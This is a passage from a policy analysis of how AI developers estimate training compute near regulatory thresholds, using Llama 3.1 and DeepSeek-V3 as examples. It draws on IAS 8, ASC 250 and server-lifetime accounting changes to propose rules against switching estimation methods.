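This is 16% above the simple formula's estimate and 8% above Erben and colleagues' detailed count. As the first section showed, the two methods should agree exactly if Meta calculated utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, and if the utilisation and the hours cover the same period. The 40% describes the main phase, while the hours may also include slower phases, interruptions and other work. Averaged over all the hours, the simple formula implies a utilisation of 35%, and the detailed count implies 37%.

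Hardware failures do not seem to explain the difference. They occurred about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Erben and colleagues also estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, used roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training compute. The remaining gap could come from slower training on long texts or from rounding in the reported utilisation.

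Every estimate for this model, from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25, is well above the European threshold and well below the American one, so its developer would gain no legal advantage from switching methods.

A wrong input could still change the result. *Llama 3.1* records that Meta trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. An outsider who did not know the format and used the 8-bit peak with the Commission's 50% utilisation would get 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that the model was above California's threshold.

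### DeepSeek-V3

The question of peak speed is harder for DeepSeek-V3, because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, did much of the training in an 8-bit format and kept some operations in longer ones. It is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the widely cited figures from DeepSeek's technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is

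6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the European threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the same formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. That would be a mistake for a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models. For other designs it gives a more general formula, the number of passes times the operations in each pass.

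DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million H800 chip-hours for the full training, nearly all of it pre-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speeds in these formats. The table gives the hardware-based estimate in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 in these units.

| Assumed utilisation | With the 16-bit peak | With the 8-bit peak |
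|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 11.9 |

Using the 8-bit peak doubles the result at any given percentage. With that peak, the model is just below the threshold at the Commission's 50% and above it at 51%. But the architecture-based estimate is only 3.3.

Utilisation is a percentage of a particular peak speed, so multiplying a percentage from runs in one number format by the peak speed for another gives the wrong result. The architecture-based estimate corresponds to 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak, and either pair gives the correct product. The usual 20% to 60% range comes largely from 16-bit training, and the 17% for the 8-bit peak falls below it.

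Epoch AI uses the peak for the format of the training run. If the developer has not reported the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. In one of its examples, the medical model MedBERT, the format and the use of the chip's specialised matrix units were both unknown, and together they could change the estimate fourfold. A run that mixes formats has no single matching peak. For the related case of one chip running several processes in different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. A regulator who applied the same approach to DeepSeek-V3 and assumed 40% utilisation would get 2.4 times the architecture-based estimate.

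A declaration such as "hardware-based" is therefore not enough for the fixed-method rule. A developer could move from 16-bit to 8-bit training but keep using the 16-bit peak and the same utilisation. Its declared method would not have changed, but its figures would leave out the gain in speed. The declaration would also have to specify how the developer chooses the peak and require it to measure utilisation against that peak.

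### Comparing the methods across 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. Their comparison is the best available evidence of how often the methods disagree, which individual examples do not show. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one set on the other had an R² of 0.897.

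An average gap of a factor of 1.4 is reassuring for ranking models or following a trend over years, but less so near a threshold, because it is wider than the 30% margin. If a developer's two estimates differ by that factor and the lower one is between 0.71 × 10^25 and 10^25, the developer can choose which side of the European threshold to report.

The standard deviation of 0.68 suggests that the gaps are very uneven. If the 1.4 is the higher estimate divided by the lower, as Erben and colleagues' later calculation implies, no pair can have a ratio below 1, so a standard deviation that large requires some ratios well above the average. For instance, 21 pairs with a ratio of 1.2 and two with a ratio of 3.5 would have an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. In that case, the choice of method would change the estimate only a little for most developers but a lot for a few.

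R² is of very little use for judging a case near the threshold. It measures how well one set of estimates predicts the other across all 23 models, and it can easily be high when the models differ enormously in size. An R² of 0.897 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. If the regression uses a logarithmic scale and the models' compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the typical error is 0.32 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.1.

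The sample is also selective. Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report training compute, and often do not comment on the method when they do, so the 23 models come from unusually open developers. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, if developers calculated their reported utilisation from token throughput. Llama 3.2 1B, with a ratio of 10, is far outside the pattern. The comparison may be a poor guide to small models that developers prune from larger ones and train with teacher models, because the chip-hours and the token formula may cover different work for these models.

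An earlier check by Epoch AI found a maximum difference of 1.7, but it covered only a few models. Epoch AI recommends counting operations where possible, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. Both positions are reasonable, since a regulator can ask for the real utilisation and may care more about catching work that a formula would miss.

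Outside estimates are rarely precise enough to settle a dispute near a threshold. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and even the highest label, "Confident", means a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three either way. A "Confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP covers about 0.33 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a "Likely" estimate, the factor is ten.

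## IAS 8: how accounting treats a change of method and a change of estimate

The fixed-method rule draws most heavily on IAS 8, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) standard on how companies choose and change their accounting methods. Listed companies in the EU and many other countries follow it. IAS 8 classifies every change to a reported figure as a change of policy, a change of estimate or the correction of an error. This classification determines whether a company must recalculate figures it has already published, so a compute rule modelled on IAS 8 would depend heavily on how a new estimation method is classified.

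IAS 8 has been titled *Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors* since 2003, but it is being renamed *Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. In April 2024 the IASB issued IFRS 18, a new standard on presenting financial statements, and moved several general requirements into IAS 8. The IASB chose the new title to fit the wider content, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (2026). The title takes effect with IFRS 18, which applies to periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier, as Grant Thornton's *Get ready for IFRS 18* (2025) notes. The paragraphs on changes and errors have the same numbers in both versions.

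### What the standard requires

An accounting policy is a principle, basis, convention, rule or practice that a company applies in preparing its accounts. An accounting estimate is an amount of money in the accounts that is subject to measurement uncertainty. If a company owns an office block as an investment, the decision to show it at fair value (roughly, what it would sell for today) instead of at cost is a policy. The fair value it then gives the building at the end of each year is an estimate.

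Paragraph 13 of the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* requires a company to apply its accounting policies consistently to similar transactions and events. IFRS Community's *Accounting Policies* says that a corporate group's combined accounts must also use consistent policies for every member. An equivalent rule for compute estimates would stop a developer from using different methods for different subsidiaries.

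Under paragraph 14, a company may change a policy only if another standard requires it, or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. In the second case, the company must apply the new policy retrospectively, which means recalculating the earlier years shown in its accounts as if it had always used that policy (paragraphs 19 to 27). IAS 8 uses the word "restatement" only for correcting errors, but the effect on the old figures is the same, so "restatement" here covers both. The company must also disclose what it changed, why the new policy is better, and the size of the adjustment to each affected line for the current year and each earlier year shown (paragraph 29).

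The American standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), illustrates the effect of restatement in its *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 154, Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005). At the start of 20X7, an invented company changes how it values its inventory, from assuming that it sells its newest goods first (LIFO) to assuming that it sells its oldest first (FIFO).

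| Net income | 20X6 | 20X7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO in both years | $540 | $470 | −13% |
| Switch without restatement | $540 | $482 | −11% |
| Switch with restatement (FIFO in both years) | $576 | $482 | −16% |

Without restatement, the switch would make the decline look smaller than it is by either method. Restating the earlier figure lets the reader compare two figures calculated in the same way. The company's note also gives the result for 20X7, the year of the change, by both methods, so the reader can see exactly how much the switch changed that result.

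A company need not restate a year if doing so is impracticable, meaning that it cannot do so even after every reasonable effort, for example because it never collected the data. It must then start from the earliest date it can. It also may not use hindsight when it restates. For example, when it corrects its old estimate of sick leave owed to employees, it must ignore a severe flu season that came afterwards.

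A company may need to revise an estimate because circumstances have changed or because it has new information or more experience. Unlike a change of method, a change of estimate is applied prospectively, in the current period and any future periods affected, and earlier figures stay the same (paragraphs 36 to 38). For example, a retailer that raises the share of customers it expects not to pay from 2% to 3% records the extra loss this year and leaves last year's profit unchanged. The company must disclose the nature and amount of the change (paragraph 39). The longer server lifetimes that large technology companies have adopted are changes of this type.

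The remaining category is prior period errors, which are omissions and misstatements caused by a company failing to use, or misusing, reliable information that was available at the time and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain. They include arithmetic mistakes, oversights and fraud. A company must correct material errors by restating the earlier figures and disclosing the amounts (paragraphs 41 to 49).

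Accounting errors normally matter only if they are material, meaning that they could influence a reader's decisions. Under paragraph 41, however, accounts do not comply if they contain even immaterial errors that a company made intentionally to achieve a particular presentation. This exception would be very useful for compute, because a developer that cut 2% from its total to report 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.01 × 10^25 could not defend itself by saying that 2% is small. The European Commission's 30% margin has no explicit exception of this kind.

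### The 2021 amendment

For years, IAS 8 defined a policy and a "change in accounting estimate", but not an estimate, and companies had trouble telling a change of policy from a change of estimate. Some may have taken advantage of the confusion. Disclosure Hub's *Definition of accounting estimates* (2021), a practitioner's commentary, suggests that companies sometimes argued that a plain error correction was something else, to avoid a visible restatement. This is only one person's experience, but the incentive is plausible, and an AI developer would have the same one.

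The IASB's *Definition of Accounting Estimates* (2021) supplied the missing definition for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2023. It defines an estimate as a figure that a company produces, using measurement techniques and inputs (paragraph 32A), to achieve an objective set by an accounting policy (paragraph 32). An early draft had defined estimates as the judgements and assumptions used to produce the figure, but the IASB changed this after feedback.

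In its published reasons for the amendment, the IASB argued that if an estimate is the output of a technique, a new technique changes the estimate but not the policy. Some respondents had worried that a valuation technique is a "practice" and so would also fit the definition of a policy. The IASB settled the question in paragraph 34A, under which the effects of a change in an input or a measurement technique are changes in estimates unless they result from correcting an error.

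The IFRS Foundation also published two examples. In one, a company has always estimated the fair value of an investment property from its expected income. After market conditions change, it switches to using market prices for comparable properties. This is a change of estimate, because the policy of measuring the property at fair value has not changed. In the other example, a company owes its employees payments linked to its share price and values the debt with a standard option-pricing formula. Revising one input, the expected volatility of the shares, is also a change of estimate.

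The same distinctions apply to compute. The policy is to report the operations used to train a model, the hardware-based and architecture-based methods are two techniques for estimating that number, and utilisation is an input, like volatility. IAS 8 covers only amounts of money, but a rule copied literally from it would let a developer switch from one method to the other without recalculating any earlier figure, as long as it disclosed the switch and its effect. This is awkward for the fixed-method rule, which is meant to control that switch, because the best-known consistency standard in accounting would treat the switch as a change of estimate, its more lenient category.

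### Whether the literal reading holds

Under paragraph 35, a change in the *measurement basis* is a change of policy. Cost and fair value, for example, are different bases because they measure different things about a building. The two compute formulas can also differ in basis. When a developer recalculates activations, a count of the operations its chips performed includes some that the standard formula leaves out, because the formula covers only the work that the model's design required. A developer that switches from the count to the formula has arguably changed what it measures as well as how, and would have to restate its earlier figures.

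The argument works only if the two quantities are clearly distinct, and the Commission's guidelines blur them by letting providers include or exclude the recalculation. Under the same paragraph 35, however, a company that finds it difficult to tell a change of policy from a change of estimate must treat it as a change of estimate. The IASB acknowledged that its amendment might not always show whether a company had changed its measurement objective or only its technique, and it referred companies in doubt to this rule. Nearly every switch of compute formula changes both a little, so the rule would decide many cases, always in favour of leaving the old figures unchanged.

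The literal reading could be even more lenient, because a change of estimate revises an earlier estimate, and a new model has none. A company that values one building from its rents, and a newly bought one from recent sales nearby, has not necessarily changed any estimate. Similarly, a developer that used chip-hours for its first model and token counts for its second could argue that it has made two first-time estimates. Paragraph 13 wouldn't prevent this, because it requires consistency only in policies, not in techniques. On this view, the developer would not even have to disclose a change.

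IFRS 13, a separate standard, partly closes this gap for fair value. It requires companies to apply valuation techniques consistently, and allows a change if the new result is equally or more representative of fair value. The word "equally" would be dangerous in a compute rule, because a developer with two methods of about the same accuracy could switch to whichever gave the lower figure. But a compute rule would do well to copy the IFRS 13 requirement that, when no market price is available, a company rely as much as possible on observable inputs and as little as possible on unobservable ones, as the IFRS Foundation describes it. A developer under the same duty would have to use the utilisation recorded in its own logs rather than a customary 40%.

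Accounting also has a precedent for treating a choice of formula as a policy. International standards let a company value interchangeable goods using FIFO or a weighted average of its costs. Some respondents to the draft of the 2021 amendment thought choosing between these could count as making an estimate. The IASB kept treating the choice as a policy because the standard on inventories already classified it that way and companies rarely change their formula. A compute rule could likewise state in one sentence that a developer's choice of estimation method is a policy. Without that sentence, a rule based on IAS 8 would probably not require restatement after a developer switches methods.

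### The American test of preferability

American companies follow a different standard, ASC 250, whose rules come from a 2005 FASB statement. It uses the word "principle" where IAS 8 uses "policy", but the basic structure is the same. Companies restate earlier figures after a change of principle or to correct an error, but not after a change of estimate. The FASB wrote the statement partly to bring American practice closer to IAS 8. Before then, companies included the whole accumulated effect of most voluntary changes of principle in their profit for the year of the change.

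Unlike IAS 8, ASC 250 has a mixed category, a "change in accounting estimate effected by a change in accounting principle". The standard example is depreciation, the gradual writing-off of an asset's cost over its life. A company may start to write off more of the cost in the early years because it has learned that the asset loses its usefulness faster than expected. The new method can't be separated from the new view of the asset, so the company doesn't restate earlier figures, just as it wouldn't for any other change of estimate. But it may make the change only if it can justify the new method as preferable, and it must make the disclosures that go with a change of principle, including why the new method is better.

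A switch of compute formula would fit the American treatment well, because new experience with a training technique often leads to a new way of measuring it, and the two effects can be hard to separate. Under that treatment, a developer would have to show that the new formula was preferable for its models, and staying below the threshold would not be an acceptable reason. Under IAS 8, the developer would have to disclose the nature and amount of the change but would not have to prove that the new method was better.

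The American definition is also broader. According to PwC, it counts a change in the method of applying a principle as a change of principle. A similar definition for compute estimates would cover a developer that keeps to its declared hardware-based method but starts to pair the peak speed for one number format with a utilisation percentage from another.

A company listed in the United States that voluntarily changes an accounting principle must also file a preferability letter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which its independent auditor agrees that the new principle is preferable, as BDO's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* describes. If the change has a material effect, the auditor's report on the accounts must include a paragraph, often called a consistency paragraph, that draws attention to it. An ordinary change of estimate requires neither the letter nor the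 paragraph, but one brought about by a change of principle counts as a change of principle for both.

The "preferable" test is loose enough to allow changes in opposite directions. In one of the FASB's two illustrations a company moves from LIFO to FIFO, in the other a company moves from FIFO to LIFO, and both assume that the company has justified its choice. The FASB adds that no single method of valuing inventory is preferable in all circumstances. The test could be stricter for compute, because a finished training run involved a definite number of operations, and the better method is the one likely to come closer to that number. But an auditor would need access to the training records to judge this, and most developers have no auditor of compute. Illinois's planned audits from 2028 might eventually provide one. In the EU, the AI Office could take the same role if providers had to send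 it their reasons before changing methods.

### Sorting the parts of a compute estimate

The table shows how the IAS 8 categories apply to each part of a compute estimate if no provision in the compute rule classifies the formula as a policy.

| Part of the estimate | Closest category | Treatment of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Policy | Restate earlier figures and give reasons |
| Formula | Measurement technique, so an estimate, unless the new formula clearly measures a different quantity | Disclose nature and amount, with no restatement |
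| Peak speed | Part of the technique (how to choose the peak) or an input (the value itself), so an estimate | Disclose, with no restatement, unless the old peak was a mistake |
| Utilisation | Input to an estimate | Disclose, with no restatement, unless the developer ignored its own records |
| Token count | Input to an estimate | The same |
| Miscount | Error | Restate |

Changing the boundary is the clearest case of a change of method. The boundary determines what the figure includes, which is closer to deciding whether an item belongs in the accounts than to measuring it. The IASB deliberately limited its definition of estimates to measurement. A developer that stopped counting synthetic data would therefore have to remove it from its earlier totals too, and could not justify the change only by the lower figure it produced.

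A change to a utilisation figure or token count can be a revised estimate or the correction of an error, depending on what the developer knew. Suppose a developer reported a run at an assumed 40% utilisation and later finds that the run achieved 55%. If it had no measurements at the time and the 55% comes from a new analysis, it has revised an estimate. If the 55% was in its logs all along, it made an error by failing to use reliable information that was available, and it must correct the published figure. For Model B, the image model in the Commission's examples, the two percentages give totals on opposite sides of the threshold. This test is probably the most useful part of IAS 8 for the problem of inputs, because it makes using a rule of thumb an error whenever the developer had the real number.

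When a new model is trained on new chips, the run has its own peak speed and utilisation. Entering these values in the same formula is consistent, and is neither a change of method nor a change of estimate.

Under IAS 8, companies do not restate old estimates, because a change of estimate, in the words of paragraph 34, "does not relate to prior periods". That makes sense for bad debts or the life of a machine, which depend on events that had not happened when the company made the estimate. But the number of operations in a training run is fixed once the run ends, and a better method applied a year later gives better information about that same number. The main reason for not restating estimates therefore largely doesn't apply to compute. This is an argument for copying the stricter treatment of policies, even where IAS 8 itself would not apply it.

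### Testing the fixed-method rule

If the compute rule classifies the method as a policy, the fixed-method rule works in the simplest case, the two-model example of the first section. A developer can no longer keep both models below the threshold by using chip-hours for one and token counts for the next.

IAS 8 does much less to constrain the first choice of method. Applying a policy to events that did not occur before is not a change (paragraph 16), so the company does not have to justify the policy against an earlier one. If no standard applies and the company develops its own policy, paragraph 10 requires the policy to produce information that is neutral and prudent, among other things. A developer that calculated the compute for its planned models by both methods and declared the lower figure would breach a duty of neutrality, but the breach would be hard to prove as long as the chosen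 method was respectable in itself.

The advantage could last. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware-based estimate was 16% higher than the estimate from the simple architecture-based formula. If all of a developer's runs had a gap of this size, it could declare the architecture-based method once and from then on train models of up to 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, as measured by the hardware-based method, without reporting more than 10^25. A developer whose runs keep growing would soon pass the threshold anyway, but one that sizes its models to stay just below it would keep the 16% allowance permanently.

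Accounting has the same weakness, but it matters less there. Under paragraph 7, a company has to follow the specific standard for an item where one exists, and it develops its own policy only where none does. These standards remove most of the choices before the consistency rule applies. Compute has no such standards, so the fixed-method rule would have to limit developers' choices almost by itself. The natural remedy is for a regulator to prescribe the method, as the Commission can do for technical documentation under Article 53(5) of the AI Act. The developer would then declare only its inputs.

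Disclosing an inappropriate first choice doesn't make it acceptable either, because under paragraph 6D a company cannot rectify an inappropriate policy by disclosing it. A company must still disclose its material policies, and a policy chosen from several permitted options is likely to count as material. It should also help readers understand its main uncertainties, for example by showing how sensitive a figure is to the methods and assumptions behind it. A developer could similarly show what its compute total would be at 30%, 40% and 50% utilisation. Applied to compute, the input-disclosure rule would supplement rules about method, not replace them.

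A more serious objection is that the rule could keep developers on a formula that new training techniques have made inaccurate. Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model writes ten tokens for every one it learns from. At about 2 operations per parameter for each token written and 6 for each token learned from, training takes about 26 operations per parameter for each token learned from. If the boundary includes the writing, a formula that only multiplies the learned tokens by 6 misses more than three quarters of this compute. A developer that declared 6 × P × D when pre-training used nearly all of its compute would report a smaller share of the real total each year, and could cite the rule as its reason for not changing.

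IAS 8 would not force the developer to change its method. Paragraph 14 limits voluntary changes but doesn't require a company to adopt a better policy when one becomes available. A compute rule would need to add that duty, for instance by requiring a new method as soon as the old one can no longer meet the 30% margin. Under the American rules, a move from a principle that is no longer generally accepted to one that is accepted counts as a change of principle. If a compute rule treated the new method the same way, the developer would recalculate its estimates for earlier models too.

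The opposite danger is that developers could avoid the rule too easily. IAS 8 also doesn't count a new policy as a change if it applies to events that "differ in substance" from earlier ones, so a company needn't give reasons for it or restate earlier figures. Because nearly every new model differs technically from the last, a developer could claim this exemption each time, for example after moving from a dense design to a mixture of experts, or from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The American wording is stricter, since it requires the events to be *clearly* different and to have *necessitated* the new principle. Moving to 8-bit numbers changes the peak speed used in the hardware formula but doesn't necessitate a different formula. A rule could also let developers declare one method for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning, and hold them to each. IAS 8 accepts separate policies for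 separate categories of items where another standard provides for them.

### Permitted change with restatement

The best reply to the problem of lock-in is the one that accounting already gives for policies. Developers may change methods, but only for a better one, and they must then recalculate their earlier models. A compute rule of this kind would have four steps:

1. The developer explains why the new method is more accurate for its models.
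2. It recalculates every earlier model still on the market by the new method.
3. It reports the newest model by both the old and the new method in the year of the change.
4. A regulator or auditor confirms that the new method is preferable before the developer relies on it.

Restatement removes most of the benefit of switching methods. In the two-model example, the developer reports Model 1 at 0.9 using the hardware-based method and wants to report Model 2 at 0.95 using the architecture-based one. If it switches, it must restate Model 1 at 1.1. One of the two models is therefore above the threshold whichever method the developer uses.

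The developer can still choose which model falls above the threshold. If it is about to withdraw Model 1, it loses little by restating that model above the threshold, and the more valuable Model 2 stays below. Restatement alone would therefore be too weak, so the developer must also show that the new method is preferable. Requiring both would be stricter than either accounting standard's treatment of a new measurement technique. IAS 8 requires neither restatement nor proof of preferability in that case, and the American mixed category requires only the proof.

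Restating a figure also makes it unclear when duties begin. If Model 1 moves from 0.9 to 1.1 × 10^25 two years after its release, its developer has missed two years of European obligations, though it may have done nothing wrong. The FASB faced a similar question about payments that depend on reported profit. In its inventory example, a company must pay 10% of its profit to employees. Under the new method, the profit for 20X6 is higher, and the company decides to pay them another $6. It records this payment in 20X7, the year of the change, and leaves the payment recorded for 20X6 unchanged. A compute rule could likewise start the duties on the date of the restatement and reserve penalties for errors. Developers would then have less reason to keep a bad method, but somewhat more reason to present an old error as a change of method.

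Restating compute should take fairly little work, because a developer has only a few models to recalculate, while a company may have thousands of assets. Hindsight is also less of a problem, since token counts and chip-hours do not depend on what managers intended at the time. But the developer needs the records. In the FASB's other inventory example, the company has lost its older purchase records and may apply the new method only from the year its information is complete. A developer that had kept chip-hours but no token counts could claim the same relief, and would benefit from having kept poor records. To prevent this, the rule would have to require developers to store the inputs for both methods from the first run, including for models they believe are below the threshold.

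## Server lifetimes at large technology companies: disclosed changes of estimate

Large technology companies have repeatedly changed how long they expect their servers to last, and a single change can move billions of dollars of profit from one year to another. Because such a revision is a change of estimate, the company discloses it but does not restate earlier years' results. An AI developer that revised its utilisation figure under the input-disclosure rule would be in much the same position.

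### How a longer life raises profit

A company depreciates a server over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. Usually, the company deducts an equal part of the server's cost from each year's profit.

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers. The table shows its yearly depreciation, in billions of dollars, if it assumes a four-year life, a six-year life, or a four-year life that it extends to six after two years.

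| Year | Four years | Six years | Four, changed to six after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the company uses a six-year life from the start, profit before tax is $5 billion higher in each of the first four years and $10 billion lower in each of the last two. Changing the life after year 2 has a larger immediate effect, because the company spreads the remaining $30 billion over four years instead of two and the yearly charge falls from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. That is lower than the charge under either life applied throughout, because the company does not go back and reduce the $15 billion it charged in each of the first two years.

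The total is always $60 billion, so a longer life only delays the cost, but a company that buys more servers every year can keep delaying it. If its purchases grow by 50% a year and reach $60 billion this year, its depreciation charge this year is about $36 billion with four-year lives and $27 billion with six-year lives. Such growth is currently realistic. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that capital spending on AI rose from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026.

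### Nine changes at four companies

The table lists changes in estimated server lifetimes at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft since 2021. The amounts are for the first year of each change. Where the table has a dash, the company may still have given an amount or reason.

| Company and date | Change in useful life | Depreciation | Net income | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2021 | Servers 3 to 4 years, some network equipment 3 to 5 | – | – | – |
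| Amazon, January 2022 | Servers 4 to 5, networking 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion | +$2.8 billion | Better hardware, software and data-centre design |
| Meta, second quarter of 2022 | Servers 4 to 4.5 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, July 2022 | Servers and network equipment 4 to 6 | – | – | More efficient operation through software, advances in technology |
| Meta, fourth quarter of 2022 | Servers 4.5 to 5 | – | – | – |
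| Alphabet, January 2023 | Servers 4 to 6, some network equipment 5 to 6 | −$3.9 billion | +$3.0 billion | Completed an assessment |
| Amazon, January 2024 | Servers 5 to 6 | −$3.2 billion | +$2.5 billion | – |
| Amazon, January 2025 | Some servers and networking 6 to 5 | +$1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion | Faster technology development, especially in AI |
| Meta, January 2025 | Most servers and network assets to 5.5, from a range of 4 to 5 | −$2.9 billion | +$2.6 billion | Completed an assessment |

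Two trade publications reported the earlier changes: Converge Digest covered Alphabet's first, and The Stack covered Meta's two steps in 2022. Alphabet's results for 2023 give the figures for its second change. In two compilations of company filings, Hudson Labs quotes the reasons Amazon gave in 2022 (*Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*) and the reasons Microsoft gave for its change (*Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*).

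The companies disclosed little about their reasons. Amazon and Microsoft each wrote one sentence citing better technology, a claim outsiders cannot test. Alphabet in 2023 and Meta in 2025 said only that they had completed an assessment, which they did not publish.

In January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate for servers from five years to 5.5. Amazon (2026), in its annual report for 2025, attributed its change to the pace of technology, particularly AI. Meta was buying AI hardware in the same market, and its longer estimate added $1.00 to its earnings per share, according to the annual report quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta started from a lower figure, as the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet points out, and its new estimate falls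 between the five and six years Amazon now uses, so the two companies differ less than their opposite changes suggest.

Eight of the nine changes raised profit, as one would expect either if managers were using the estimate to improve their results or if servers were lasting longer. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how long the companies actually kept their equipment. Amazon provides some evidence in its 2024 note *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*. It reports that it decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 and an expected $0.6 billion in 2025. It made most of these decisions within a year of extending its server lives to six years.

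### Undoing a change

When a company discloses the effect of a change of estimate, readers can remove it from that year's results. Amazon's net income rose from $30.4 billion in 2023 to $59.2 billion in 2024, an increase of 95%. Without the $2.5 billion from longer estimated server lives, 2024 net income would have been $56.7 billion, an increase of 87%.

A rough version of the same adjustment is possible for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, whose operating margin rose from 30.3% in the third quarter of 2023 to 38.1% a year later. Longer server lives reduced Amazon's depreciation in the later quarter by $760 million, or 2.8% of AWS's sales of $27.5 billion. Even if all of the saving went to AWS, it would account for 2.8 points of the 7.8-point rise. *Amazon 4Q'24 Update*, from the analyst newsletter MBI Deep Dives, puts the effect on the AWS margin at 2 points. An analyst can therefore make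 the adjustment, but a few careful newsletters are not evidence that investors in general do so, or that share prices reflect it.

Companies also report results without the effect of a change in estimate when it suits them. In its annual report for the 2024 financial year, Microsoft said that the gross margin of its cloud business fell slightly, to 71%, but rose slightly excluding the change in server lives. This was probably because the benefit of the change was fading, as equipment that Microsoft would have finished depreciating under the old four-year life was still adding to its costs under the new one.

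The adjustment becomes harder after the first year. Amazon's note on its estimates for 2025 gives the effect of shortening server lifetimes that year, but not the continuing effect of lengthening them in 2024, which still applied to much of its equipment. To compare 2022 to 2025 on a consistent basis, a reader would have to model the ages of Amazon's servers. Restating past results would have provided comparable figures for the earlier years shown in each report.

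The disclosed amounts are not always comparable between companies because they can cover different sets of assets. Meta's $2.9 billion covers only equipment in service at the end of 2024. Amazon's $1.4 billion also covers equipment it bought during 2025; it had expected only about $0.7 billion from the equipment it already owned.

Vague descriptions of what changed are also a problem. Amazon shortened the lives of "a subset" of its equipment without giving the subset's size. Meta (2025) announced longer lives for "certain" servers and network assets, and its annual report a year later referred to "most" of them. Microsoft has given the same range for servers and network equipment, two to six years, for three financial years. Its average could move within that range as it buys different equipment, without any change to the published range. Similarly, a developer that disclosed its utilisation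 only as "30% to 50%" could change the figure it used without changing its disclosure, and for a model near a compute threshold, that range would give estimates both above and below the threshold.

A company can also change several estimates at once. In the note announcing the shorter server lives, Amazon lengthened the life of some heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. It expected this to add $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, more than the $0.7 billion it expected to lose from the shorter lives of existing servers. There is no evidence that Amazon chose one change to offset the other, and the combined effect was still negative because of the early retirements. But a reader who saw only the server change would have missed the gain from the heavy equipment. A developer could likewise lower its utilisation figure and correct its peak speed upwards in the same compute report, so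 each change should be listed separately.

### Microsoft's change of 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft announced on its earnings call that it was extending the expected lives of its data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years (Microsoft, 2026). It expected the change to have little effect on profit but a large effect on capital expenditure, the total it reports as spent on long-term assets. This change is the closest parallel to a compute threshold because it moved some of Microsoft's spending across an accounting boundary.

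The effect comes from how companies classify leases. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life is generally a finance lease, which is accounted for much like a purchase. Other leases are usually operating leases. Companies commonly set the threshold at 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new building covers 100% of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so a longer estimated life can turn a finance lease into an operating lease without any change to the building or the contract. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure and excludes operating leases.

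Microsoft therefore lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed. Microsoft explained the cause, but someone who saw only the totals before and after the change could easily mistake the lower figure for a cut in planned investment.

Near 10^25 FLOP, a small change to the utilisation estimate can likewise move a model from one legal category to the other, even though the training run is unchanged. Accountants would usually measure a change by its effect on profit, and by that measure Microsoft's was minimal. A compute note should therefore always state whether a change crosses a threshold, even if the change in FLOP is small.

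### The dispute over AI chips

The largest controversy about server lives concerns estimates that the companies have mostly not changed. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating how long AI chips last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", the Albany Advertiser reported. He estimated that it would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and could overstate profits by roughly 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta.

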